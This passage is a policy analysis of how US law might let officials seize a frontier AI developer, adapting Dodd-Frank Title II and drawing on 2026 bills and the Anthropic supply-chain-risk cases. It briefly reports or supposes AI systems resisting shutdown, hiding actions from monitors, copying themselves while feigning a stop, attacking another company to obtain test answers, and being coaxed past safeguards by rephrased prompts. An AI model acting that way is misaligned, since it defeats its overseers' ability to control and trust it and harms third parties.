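Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 to deal with AI systems that escape control, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include a system interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitors, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.

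This depends on something that has already happened, so officials would have to forecast less than under the FRONTIER Act. But the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". That same week, as Semafor reported, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to get the answers to a hacking test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and models that attack another company's database have plainly left that environment. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied.

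The definition in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, by contrast, is too broad. It counts a system as out of control if the system "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers, which describes many ordinary software bugs. This does little harm in a research program, but in a seizure law it would let officials take over almost any developer.

A failed shutdown would probably be the clearest evidence for seizing a developer. Officials could order the developer to switch a system off and see whether it stops, much as creditors test whether a bank can pay by asking for their money. They would have a result within hours, though a capable system might copy itself elsewhere and then appear to stop. Seizure makes sense mainly when the managers could stop the system but won't, because if the developer's own engineers couldn't stop it, a receiver's staff probably couldn't either.

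### Refusal to adopt ordered safeguards

Refusing an order is the easiest of these grounds to establish. Officials compare the written order with what the company had done by the deadline, which might take a day. This ground also lets the owners keep the company by complying, which matters much more for a profitable developer than for a failing bank.

If violating an order is the ground for seizure, the officials who write the order could create that ground by demanding something impossible or unrelated to safety. Governments sometimes treat disagreement as danger, as when the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use its models. A violation should therefore count only if the order is specific, addresses a defined danger, and has been open to challenge in court.

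A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would make conduct the ground for ending a company. According to the bill's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a company that tried to evade the ban would face the "corporate death penalty". The ban covers systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, so officials would still have to measure a system's capabilities to know whether the company had broken the law.

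The most defensible ground would probably require officials to show both that a particular model posed an imminent catastrophic risk and that the developer had defied a lawful order that would have removed that risk. The risk would justify the seizure, and a judge could check whether the developer had defied the order. This combination doesn't come from a published proposal.

This combination would not cover a developer that cooperated but was incompetent, or an emergency too sudden for an order. Briefly taking over the relevant computers might be enough in those cases.

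### The 2026 restrictions on model releases

Title II requires the Secretary to find that no private alternative would prevent a firm's default. The equivalent for AI would be a finding that no lesser measure is adequate, and the events of mid-2026 make this finding hard to skip. The Center for American Progress (2026) gives the sequence:

- On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI that led to a "voluntary framework" for frontier models. The order stated that it did not authorize "mandatory governmental licensing".
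- On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them.
- On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. It said the government had asked it to.
- On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release of GPT-5.6.
- In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework but didn't publish it.

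Lawfare reports that informal negotiations ended both restrictions.

Export controls can reach a product sold within the United States because the law defines "export" broadly. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, showing a controlled item to a foreign citizen inside the country can count as an export. A developer that can't tell which of its users are foreign may have to block all users.

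The government therefore removed a leading model from public use without replacing any managers. This is strong evidence that measures short of seizure exist, but not that they would always be adequate. Restrictions on access do little about a model that is dangerous inside the developer's own data centers, and they work only if the developer's managers obey, as those at OpenAI and Anthropic did.

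The episode also shows how a power without a defined ground works in practice. Ball complained in June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. In August, ARI (2026) still described the criteria as "unspecified". The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but warns that a President could use the same power to favor a company in which his family had invested.

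The FRONTIER Act would replace these improvised restrictions with emergency orders, which could also cover a developer's internal use of a model:

1. The Secretary of Commerce issues a provisional order after a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most.
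3. The Secretary can then issue a final order, with written reasons, for 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.
4. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets the conditions stated in it.

Violations could bring a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day and, if willful, up to ten years in prison. A seizure law could apply when these penalties fail to prevent violations.

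The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any official, including the President, to restrict a developer because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A seizure would also restrict the developer, so any seizure law Congress passed would have to refer expressly to the act.

Another suggested route is the Defense Production Act, which lets the President "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defense. New Consensus would use it to keep a failing developer's computers and models out of a bankruptcy sale. The Institute for Law & AI notes that nobody has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and that the act's authorization was due to expire in September 2025. Even if the act is in force, directing how a company uses its computers is a much narrower power than replacing its board.

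### The seven findings, translated

The following versions are worked out from Title II and don't come from a published proposal.

| Title II finding | Version for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| The company is in default or in danger of default | A named model poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Failure and ordinary bankruptcy would harm financial stability | Leaving the company under its present managers and ordinary law would probably lead to catastrophic harm |
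| No viable private alternative exists | No lesser measure, such as a suspension order or an outside monitor, would be adequate |
| The effect on creditors and shareholders is appropriate | The effect on owners, staff and users is proportionate to the danger |
| Receivership would avoid or reduce the harm | Seizure would reduce the risk by enough to justify its costs |
| A regulator has ordered the conversion of convertible debt | The developer has defied a lawful and specific safety order |
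| The company is a financial company | The company is a frontier AI developer |

The expected benefit of seizure should be counted as the damage it would prevent beyond what the best lesser measure would. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $20 billion. A suspension order would cut the chance to 0.5%, and seizure would cut it to 0.4%. Seizure would then reduce the expected loss by only $1 billion more than suspension, and would not be worth an extra $10 billion in costs. If the managers ignored the order, however, the chance would stay at 2%, and seizure would reduce the expected loss by $16 billion. Seizure can therefore be justified when a developer defies a suspension order, even if the danger alone would not justify it.

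Nobody could estimate these probabilities so exactly, but officials could at least explain why they expected the suspension to fail. They would also have to consider who else has the technology, because seizing one developer achieves little if a rival will have an equally dangerous model three months later. The government may also misuse the model. In Hyperdimensional, Ball argues that bad outcomes are more likely when only a few powerful groups, including the federal government, have access to the best AI.

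Users would need more attention than Title II gives them. If hospitals and power companies depend on a model, switching it off could hurt people the same day. The AI Kill Switch Act would have officials consider this risk when writing shutdown rules, along with measures such as moving users to a backup or an earlier version. A seizure law could require the same analysis before a takeover.

### Which developers the law would cover

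Title II identifies a financial company mainly by the source of its revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan would identify AI developers by their size, measured for example by annual spending on AI research. They propose this for regulation in general and don't discuss seizure, but their reasons apply there too. A company's spending is in its accounts, while the computing power used to train a model is hard to define and predicts the model's abilities less and less well. Their example is OpenAI's o1-mini, which beat many larger models at coding although its training probably used far less computing power than the usual legal threshold.

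The FRONTIER Act uses both kinds of test:

| Class | Test |
|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations |
| Large frontier developer | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years |

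Emergency orders would apply to all three classes, so they would depend only on the computing threshold. Officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. A developer that found a more efficient way to train a dangerous model could therefore stay below the threshold and escape the orders.

The size tests also have a gap, because a company must meet both the revenue and the spending figures. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion and sold nothing would not count as large. Spending alone would be the better test for a seizure law. It would be easy to check and hard to manipulate, but it would not measure danger, so it could never be a sufficient ground for seizure.

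### Who would hold the three keys

Published bills and proposals would give several bodies a role in AI emergencies. None would require these bodies' approval for a seizure, so the arguments below are inferences from the roles they would have.

| Candidate | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | It runs CAISI and export controls, and would issue orders under the FRONTIER Act | It would be judging whether a company had defied its own order |
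| Energy Department | It runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and is used to classified testing | The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would also have it plan for nationalization, so it might not be neutral |
| Department of Homeland Security | It protects critical infrastructure, and would order shutdowns under the AI Kill Switch Act | Its experience is in security more than in testing AI models |
| Director of National Intelligence | The intelligence agencies are the likeliest to know if a foreign state has stolen a model | The developer might never see the evidence |
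| A new industry regulator | It could pay enough to hire technical experts | Developers might be voting on whether to seize a competitor |

Supporters of the last idea want an AI version of FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) names Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis among them. Lawfare describes a proposal under White House review in which the new regulator would report to the SEC.

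Such a body could supply evidence, but letting it decide whether to seize a developer would be legally risky. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably could not lawfully hold that much unsupervised power.

In June, Ball wrote that senior officials had dismissed CAISI's new head within days of hiring him, and that its staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis over Mythos. An agency in that condition could not have checked anyone's claim about whether a model was dangerous.

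Each agency could answer a separate question. Commerce would bring the case, since it would have issued the order that the developer defied. The Energy Department would confirm the danger from its own tests, and Homeland Security would confirm that a shutdown order would not be enough. Under Title II, by contrast, the two boards and the Secretary consider many of the same questions.

The President could fire all three department heads at will, so requiring their agreement would add expertise and a written record but little independence. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed private verifiers, who would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if they found an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress could add an outside check by requiring such a report before any seizure. The check would be imperfect because the developer would choose the verifier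 and a Commerce official could revoke the verifier's license.

### Nationalization and partial ownership

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have the Energy Department develop options, "including potential nationalization", for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. It would not give anyone the power to seize a developer. The department would send Congress its first plan for federal oversight within 360 days. Testing models before choosing a legal response is sensible, though a year is a long time at the current pace of AI development.

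Sanders has proposed partial public ownership instead. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would take 50% of each "systemically important" AI company's shares as a tax and put them in a public fund. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, and its commissioners would have to promote public safety, worker welfare, fair competition and other goals. The bill cites suggestions for public wealth funds from OpenAI and Anthropic.

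Supporters argue that public ownership would share the profits of AI and make the companies more responsible. The American Action Forum replies that giving the government a role in corporate decisions would create perverse incentives and slow innovation.

Unlike seizure, shared ownership would apply to every company in the class, so officials could not single out one they disliked. They also would not need to prove an emergency. But a shareholder can't switch off a dangerous model overnight, and half the shares may not be enough to outvote the other owners. The government would also earn more when the companies sold more, which would give it a reason to tolerate risky releases.

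## How courts would review a national security ground for seizure

No court has reviewed the seizure of an AI developer, but two courts have reviewed a milder measure on nearly the same facts, and they disagreed. In March 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, designated Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a supply chain risk under two statutes. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was illegal retaliation for speech. In September the D.C. Circuit, which would hear any Title II appeal, upheld the other.

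### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms had always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That fall the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

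On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company.

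The four-page memorandum that justified the designation came afterwards. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, wrote it on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

Both statutes require a written finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but they differ in other ways:

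| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage or manipulation counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Notice to the company beforehand | Not required by the statute | Required, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
| Court that heard the challenge | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August | The government won on 25 September |

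### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it. Under the test she used, the company had to show that its speech was a substantial motive, and the government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech. The first part was easy to show because Michael's memorandum cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk. The government failed on the second part because Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years and nobody had called them a security risk until the dispute became public.

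Lin also ruled that Anthropic should have had a hearing first. The main risk cited in the memorandum was that Anthropic could switch Claude off or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic answered that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before use. The government offered no evidence against this. Michael had repeated the memorandum's warning in a court declaration on 17 March but left it out of his next one a week later.

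This is good evidence for hearing a developer before acting on a technical claim about its product. It also suggests that a day may be too short. The government did not give up its main technical argument until 15 days after Anthropic sued, even though it rested on a simple mistake about who could log in to what. A dispute about what a model can do would be much harder to settle.

The designation also failed under administrative law. Lin read section 3252 as aimed at covert sabotage, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. Hegseth had stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. An intelligence official was supposed to assess the risk, but Michael had done it. Lin set the designation aside but left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic.

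Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a mission-critical AI system reserves control over lawful military uses. Commanders do need to know beforehand whether a tool will work, but that is a reason to buy a different tool, which Lin's order allowed.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, saw the same dispute as a disagreement over a contract. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), he found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk under section 4713. That support did not depend on the mistaken claim about remote access. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a recent argument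 over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

*Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (law professor Eugene Volokh, Reason, 2026) reproduces the majority's answer to the retaliation claim. Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he saw no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had kept giving it work. The Pentagon acted only when the company refused a term the Pentagon considered essential. Katsas thought Hegseth's "pungent" post about the company was also mainly about that refusal.

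The timeline can't show whether the government was responding to Anthropic's refusal of the term or to its criticism of the government, because both came in the same public statement. Katsas's account explains well why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude. Lin's account seems stronger on why officials called the company a threat to national security when they could have just ended the contracts. But Lin was also reviewing the President's order and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, which made the government's conduct look much more like punishment.

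The majority held that the Pentagon could satisfy due process by notifying Anthropic promptly after the exclusion and then letting it respond. In practice, the process was slow. Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and it reached Anthropic on 19 March, according to the company's brief (Anthropic, 2026). On 17 April, the company asked the Pentagon to rescind the designation (MLex, *Anthropic says supply chain risk designation 'fit for decision' on appeal*). The Pentagon refused in early June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*).

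Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that section 4713 did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not need to decide the free-speech claim.

On 13 October Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing, including by the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when the legislative history pointed to different threats. The court had not yet ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would take the case. He points to three major cases since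 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive. If he is right, the September ruling may not survive as a precedent.

### What carries over to a seizure

The government would cite the September ruling in any case about seizing a developer, but the ruling's free-speech reasoning would be of limited help. Katsas reasoned that the First Amendment doesn't force the Pentagon to keep a supplier it distrusts. In a seizure, the government would be using its power over a private company that may never have sold it anything, and courts give officials less room to penalize speech when they govern than when they buy.

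The due process part applies better to a seizure, because it suggests that in an emergency the hearing can come later. But exclusion from military work left Anthropic with its property, managers and other customers, so a court would probably want stronger evidence of urgency before it let officials take a whole company before a hearing. When the same judges refused to suspend the exclusion in April, they said that what counts as urgent enough for shortened procedures is a "novel and difficult" question, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

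The judges' remarks about AI should worry developers more. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the oral argument in May, Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". In the California case, the government conceded that this is equally true of every other developer's models. If unpredictability were enough to prove danger, officials could seize any developer they chose. A seizure law should therefore require them to show how the particular model differs from others.

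Both courts also applied the arbitrary-and-capricious standard to much the same Pentagon reasoning and reached opposite results. A developer can win under that standard, but nobody could say in advance how likely it would be to win.

### Evidence the developer can't see

If officials base a seizure on intelligence reports, the developer may have to answer evidence it isn't allowed to read. The leading case is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, had bought wind farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training area. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, objected, and in 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects. Ralls had made its case to the committee without learning what the objection was.

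The D.C. Circuit ruled that Ralls had lost its property without due process. Before ordering the sale, the government should have told Ralls about the decision it was considering, shown it the unclassified evidence, and let it respond. The court didn't require the government to share classified evidence, and it didn't review the President's judgment about the danger, because Congress had barred courts from doing so. Ralls eventually settled with the government and sold the projects.

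*Ralls* is a better precedent for an AI developer than the banking cases because the government was taking a solvent owner's property on security grounds. But the right to see unclassified evidence, which the court recognized in that case, may offer little protection, because a developer could receive all of that evidence and still not learn why officials think the company is dangerous.

The same court has applied this rule outside foreign investment. In August 2026 it held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond before listing it as a "Chinese military company". The government can skip this step only if it shows a particular need for urgency, according to the Northern District of California order. One accepted example is a suspected terrorist group that would move its money if warned. A developer that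 might copy its model to a foreign server would be a close equivalent, but officials would need evidence that the developer in question might do so.

Courts have found partial remedies for the secrecy problem. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury* (2012), the Ninth Circuit held that the Treasury, which had frozen an Oregon charity's assets, should have considered giving the charity an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance read the file. The charity still lost on that point because the court thought neither step would have changed the outcome.

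The district court in Washington knows how to manage secret evidence because it hears the Guantánamo detention cases, in which cleared lawyers have read such evidence for years. But the lawyers can't discuss what they have read with their clients. The same restriction would hurt an AI developer badly, since its engineers are the people most likely to notice a technical mistake in the evidence. The government also decides who gets a clearance and, under *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), courts rarely second-guess such decisions. Congress could require the executive to clear a small group of lawyers and AI specialists in advance, so that a developer could choose from people ready to start.

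Secret evidence may matter less often than these problems suggest. The government put its entire record against Anthropic on the public docket. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or see it banned in the United States, and it did so without using the classified evidence available to it. The Court accepted the government's concern that China could obtain data on 170 million American users, and deferred to the government's predictions about what China might do.

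*TikTok* would help the government in two ways. First, the Court deferred to the government's judgment about a future danger even when a law burdened speech. Second, it upheld the law although the government had offered two reasons for it, protecting users' data from China and stopping China from manipulating what the app showed people. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the reason about manipulation concerned the content of speech, but found that Congress would have passed the law to protect the data alone. Officials accused of retaliating against a developer would similarly argue that the danger was reason enough to seize it.

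The differences are large, though. Congress made the decision itself, after years of debate, and gave the company about nine months to sell. The risk came from a foreign adversary's control of the app. An American developer facing one official's decision on a Friday evening could reasonably ask the court for closer scrutiny.

### Emergency surveillance

Congress has already created a process for officials who need to act secretly before a judge can rule. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), the government normally needs an order from a special court of life-tenured judges before it wiretaps a suspected foreign agent in the United States. In an emergency, the Attorney General can approve the wiretap immediately, but must tell a judge when approving it and apply for an order within seven days.

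If the judge refuses or doesn't issue an order within seven days, the wiretap must stop, and the government generally can't use what it recorded. Under Title II, by contrast, the seizure goes ahead if the judge doesn't rule in time.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act originally gave the government 24 hours to apply for a court order after authorizing emergency surveillance. Congress raised the limit to 72 hours in 2001 and to seven days in 2008, after officials complained that they needed more time to prepare applications. Title II of Dodd-Frank gives a firm's lawyers 24 hours to understand a case, gather evidence and answer it, though government lawyers who already knew their case found a day too short to write it up.

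Unlike a seizure, a wiretap leaves the target's property alone, and the government can destroy a recording more easily than it can give back a company. The target of a wiretap gets no hearing, so nobody challenges the government's account. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the department's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. One-sided review may be acceptable for a few days, but it would be a poor way to decide who owns an AI developer.

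### A petition, hour by hour

The following scenario, which doesn't come from a published proposal, applies Title II's hearing, unchanged, to a solvent developer with $50 billion in annual revenue. The Commerce Department has ordered the developer to suspend a model, and the developer has refused, calling the order unlawful. Its chief executive has often criticized the President. In that hearing, the judge could review only whether the company is a frontier AI developer, which it admits, and whether the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

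Officials file the sealed petition at 6 p.m. on Friday. The company receives reports of tests in which the model helped plan an attack with a biological weapon. It doesn't receive the classified annex that explains why officials think the danger is imminent. The law has a disclosure ban like Title II's, so asking an outside biologist for help could be a crime.

By 9 p.m. the company has found two lawyers with security clearances, which it can do only because it already works for the Pentagon. The government lets them read the classified annex in a secure room. One claim seems technically odd to them, but they can't ask an engineer about it.

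Meanwhile the engineers try to repeat the tests. If there are 200 four-hour tasks and the company can run 50 at once, the work takes 16 hours and ends at 1 p.m. on Saturday. Biologists would then have five hours to judge whether the model's answers would work in a laboratory.

The hearing starts at 9 a.m., before the results are in. The company argues that the testers had turned off the model's safeguards. Officials reply that a thief or a rogue employee could turn them off too. Both arguments are sensible, so under a deferential standard the government wins, because the judge only has to find the officials' conclusion reasonable.

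The company then says that the petition is revenge. It has the President's public remarks, but it needs the government's internal messages to show that those remarks explain the decision. Anthropic's best evidence was the date on Michael's memorandum and his friendly email two days later, and Anthropic didn't see the memorandum until after it had sued. No judge could order a search for such documents and read the results by 6 p.m. Officials planning a secret petition would also probably be more careful than Hegseth about what they posted online.

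Suppose that two hours before the deadline, the judge has real doubts about the petition but can't identify a definite error. She must give written reasons to reject it, and if she writes nothing by the deadline, the petition succeeds.

A law that copied Title II word for word would have the judge decide the hardest question but would not let her review the easiest one, whether the company had defied the suspension order. Defiance takes the place of the debt conversion order among the seven findings, and under Title II no judge reviews that finding.

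### Keeping Title II's hearing

Congress could choose among at least three kinds of review, and each has a reasonable case. (These applications to AI are worked out from Title II and the case law.)

Title II's hearing makes the most sense if another court has already considered the danger. If the developer had challenged the suspension order in ordinary proceedings, with weeks to prepare, and lost, a sealed one-day hearing would only have to decide whether the company was obeying the order. The owners would keep their company until a judge had looked at the evidence, and managers would have little chance to copy or delete the model first. Congress would need to let the judge review the finding that the company disobeyed. It should probably also drop the rule that grants the petition automatically if the judge misses the deadline, since a judge with so little to decide should be able to meet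 it.

There is no earlier case to draw on, so the hour-by-hour example illustrates the problem. The company gets a hearing before the takeover but can't use it to test the government's main claim, so the hearing protects the company less than it appears to.

### A short sealed freeze

Congress could instead separate the urgent decision from the difficult one:

1. Officials apply to a judge under seal, without telling the company, and show good reason to think that a particular model is dangerous and that a warning would make things worse.
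2. The judge forbids the company to copy, delete, release or further train that model. Officials enter the data centers to make sure. The owners and managers keep the company.
3. The company gets notice at once, along with the unclassified evidence, and is free to speak publicly.
4. Within 14 days the judge holds a full hearing, with cleared lawyers and an independent technical expert. The government has to prove the danger.
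5. If the judge hasn't ruled by then, the freeze ends, unless she extends it once and gives reasons.

Federal judges already work this way when they issue temporary restraining orders. These orders can be issued without notice to the other side, normally last up to 14 days, and can be extended once for good cause. A judge's approval would also address another problem from *Al Haramain*, where the Ninth Circuit held that freezing the charity's assets without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment. Other courts have disagreed, but a law that provided for a judge's order would avoid the question.

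The strongest argument for a freeze is that a mistaken freeze would cost less than a mistaken seizure. Stopping all of the example company's sales for 14 days would delay about $1.9 billion in revenue, and freezing one model would delay less. The company would survive, and its engineers would have time to finish the tests.

The main objection to a freeze is that it depends on people who may not cooperate. Managers who have ignored one order might ignore another, and officials in a data center may not know what to look for. The 14-day limit could also end the freeze on a dangerous model because a judge was slow. This would be arbitrary in the same way as Title II's automatic grant, except that the delay would benefit the company instead of the government. The extension reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

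### Seizure followed by full review

An hour spent finding a judge may be too long if a thief is copying a model's weights or managers are sending them abroad. In such cases, officials could seize the company first and defend the decision in court later, as in Merrill's proposed fix for Title II. The company could then demand internal messages that might show the officials' motive, and its owners could argue their case in public.

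The Anthropic litigation shows how long court review after a seizure could take. The company filed its challenge in the D.C. Circuit on 9 March, and the court took 200 days to decide it, even on an expedited schedule. In that time, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would take in about $27 billion, all under the government's control.

The owners probably couldn't get the company back while their case was pending. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused to suspend the exclusion in April after weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war. Henderson, who later found the exclusion unlawful, sat on that panel, and the docket records no dissent from her. Even a judge who would eventually rule for the owners might therefore decline to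 halt a seizure early.

Congress would therefore need to add a deadline for the court and a ban on irreversible steps before it rules, both of which Merrill's proposal lacks. Congress would also have to leave out Title II's ban on court orders that "restrain or affect" the receiver. The government invoked a similar ban even in the California case, arguing that no court could restrain the official who runs Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as their conservator. Anthropic didn't contest this, and Lin excluded his acts as conservator from her order.

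| | Title II's hearing | Sealed freeze | Seizure first |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a judge first acts | Before the takeover | Before the freeze | After the takeover |
| When both sides can properly test the danger | Only in an earlier case, if there was one | Within 14 days | Within months, or sooner if Congress sets a deadline |
| What happens if the judge doesn't rule | The government takes the company | The freeze ends | The government keeps the company |
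| Where it works best | Defiance of an order that a court has already upheld | A disputed danger | Theft or copying in progress |

When a developer disputes the danger, the freeze seems clearly best, because it is the only one of the three that stops the model quickly and still lets the company answer before it loses everything. Defying the freeze could also be a better ground for seizure, because the company would be disobeying a judge, not just the officials who wanted to take it over. The judge would know exactly what she had ordered and could establish within hours whether the company had obeyed, without guessing at anyone's motives.

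## Running a seized AI developer and paying its owners

A Title II receiver has one job, which is to wind up a failed firm and divide what is left among the people with claims on it. Officials who seized an AI developer could have several different aims, and each would need different powers. (The applications to AI are inferences from Title II and the case law, except where a named author makes them.)

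| Aim | What the receiver would need | Staff it would depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the model weights | Every copy, and the accounts that can open them | A few security engineers |
| Pause training | Authority over the computers, and a way to check that they have stopped | A few more engineers |
| Keep services running | Computing capacity and customer contracts | Operations staff around the clock |
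| Continue development under state control | All of this, plus new chips and a great deal of money | Most of the researchers |

Title II's duty to liquidate fits none of these aims well. The FDIC can sell a bank's loans without causing extra harm, but a dangerous model stays just as dangerous under a new owner. Congress would have to choose an aim and write it into the law. A receiver who only has to secure the weights and pause training doesn't need the power to sell the company.

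Switching everything off would also do harm. After the June export controls took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline, dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability that worried officials a normal feature of any model that writes secure code (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*). Chris Wysopal, who signed it, said companies use the same models to find flaws in their own software, so the shutdown hurt defenders as well as attackers.

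### Weights, rented computers and foreign subsidiaries

The receiver would legally control the model weights as soon as it was appointed, but it wouldn't know where all the copies were or which employees could access them. Only the developer's security staff could give it this information quickly.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that private companies may be unable to stop foreign states from stealing model weights without government help. That is a good reason for the government to help guard the data centers, which it could do without taking the company from its owners. A seizure might make theft easier for the first few days, because staff would be getting requests for passwords from people they didn't know.

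Most of the computers Anthropic uses belong to other companies. According to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, Anthropic has committed at least $276 billion to three cloud companies. Google's share is about $121 billion, Amazon's $110 billion and Microsoft's $45 billion. Anthropic must pay for the capacity even if it doesn't use it, but only as the cloud companies deliver it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic's commitments for all purchases and leases, most of them for computing, total $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026.

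Spread evenly, those payments would come to about $194 million a day. A receiver that paused the company's work for 90 days would owe about $17 billion, much of it for idle machines. The receiver could stop the bills by using its Title II power to cancel burdensome contracts, though the cloud companies could claim their direct losses. But the developer would have poor prospects without computing capacity, so the receiver would have to decide early whether it meant to give the company back.

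The cloud companies also have conflicts of interest. Amazon has invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and sells rival models. Roytburg cites media reports that Amazon researchers got Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and took this finding to the White House before the June restrictions. A receiver would depend on such companies to keep the service running and would have to watch what they learned. But they could also cut off the computers a model runs on, even if its developer refused to cooperate. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centers, where the cloud companies couldn't do this.

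Foreign subsidiaries are harder to control. Title II lets the FDIC appoint itself receiver only of US-chartered subsidiaries. The FDIC could still use the parent's shares to replace a foreign subsidiary's directors, but a foreign court or government might object, especially if the subsidiary held a copy of the weights. Title II requires the FDIC to coordinate with foreign financial authorities, who have their own reasons to want an orderly outcome. A foreign government that relied on the model might prefer to keep it running.

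### Researchers who can resign

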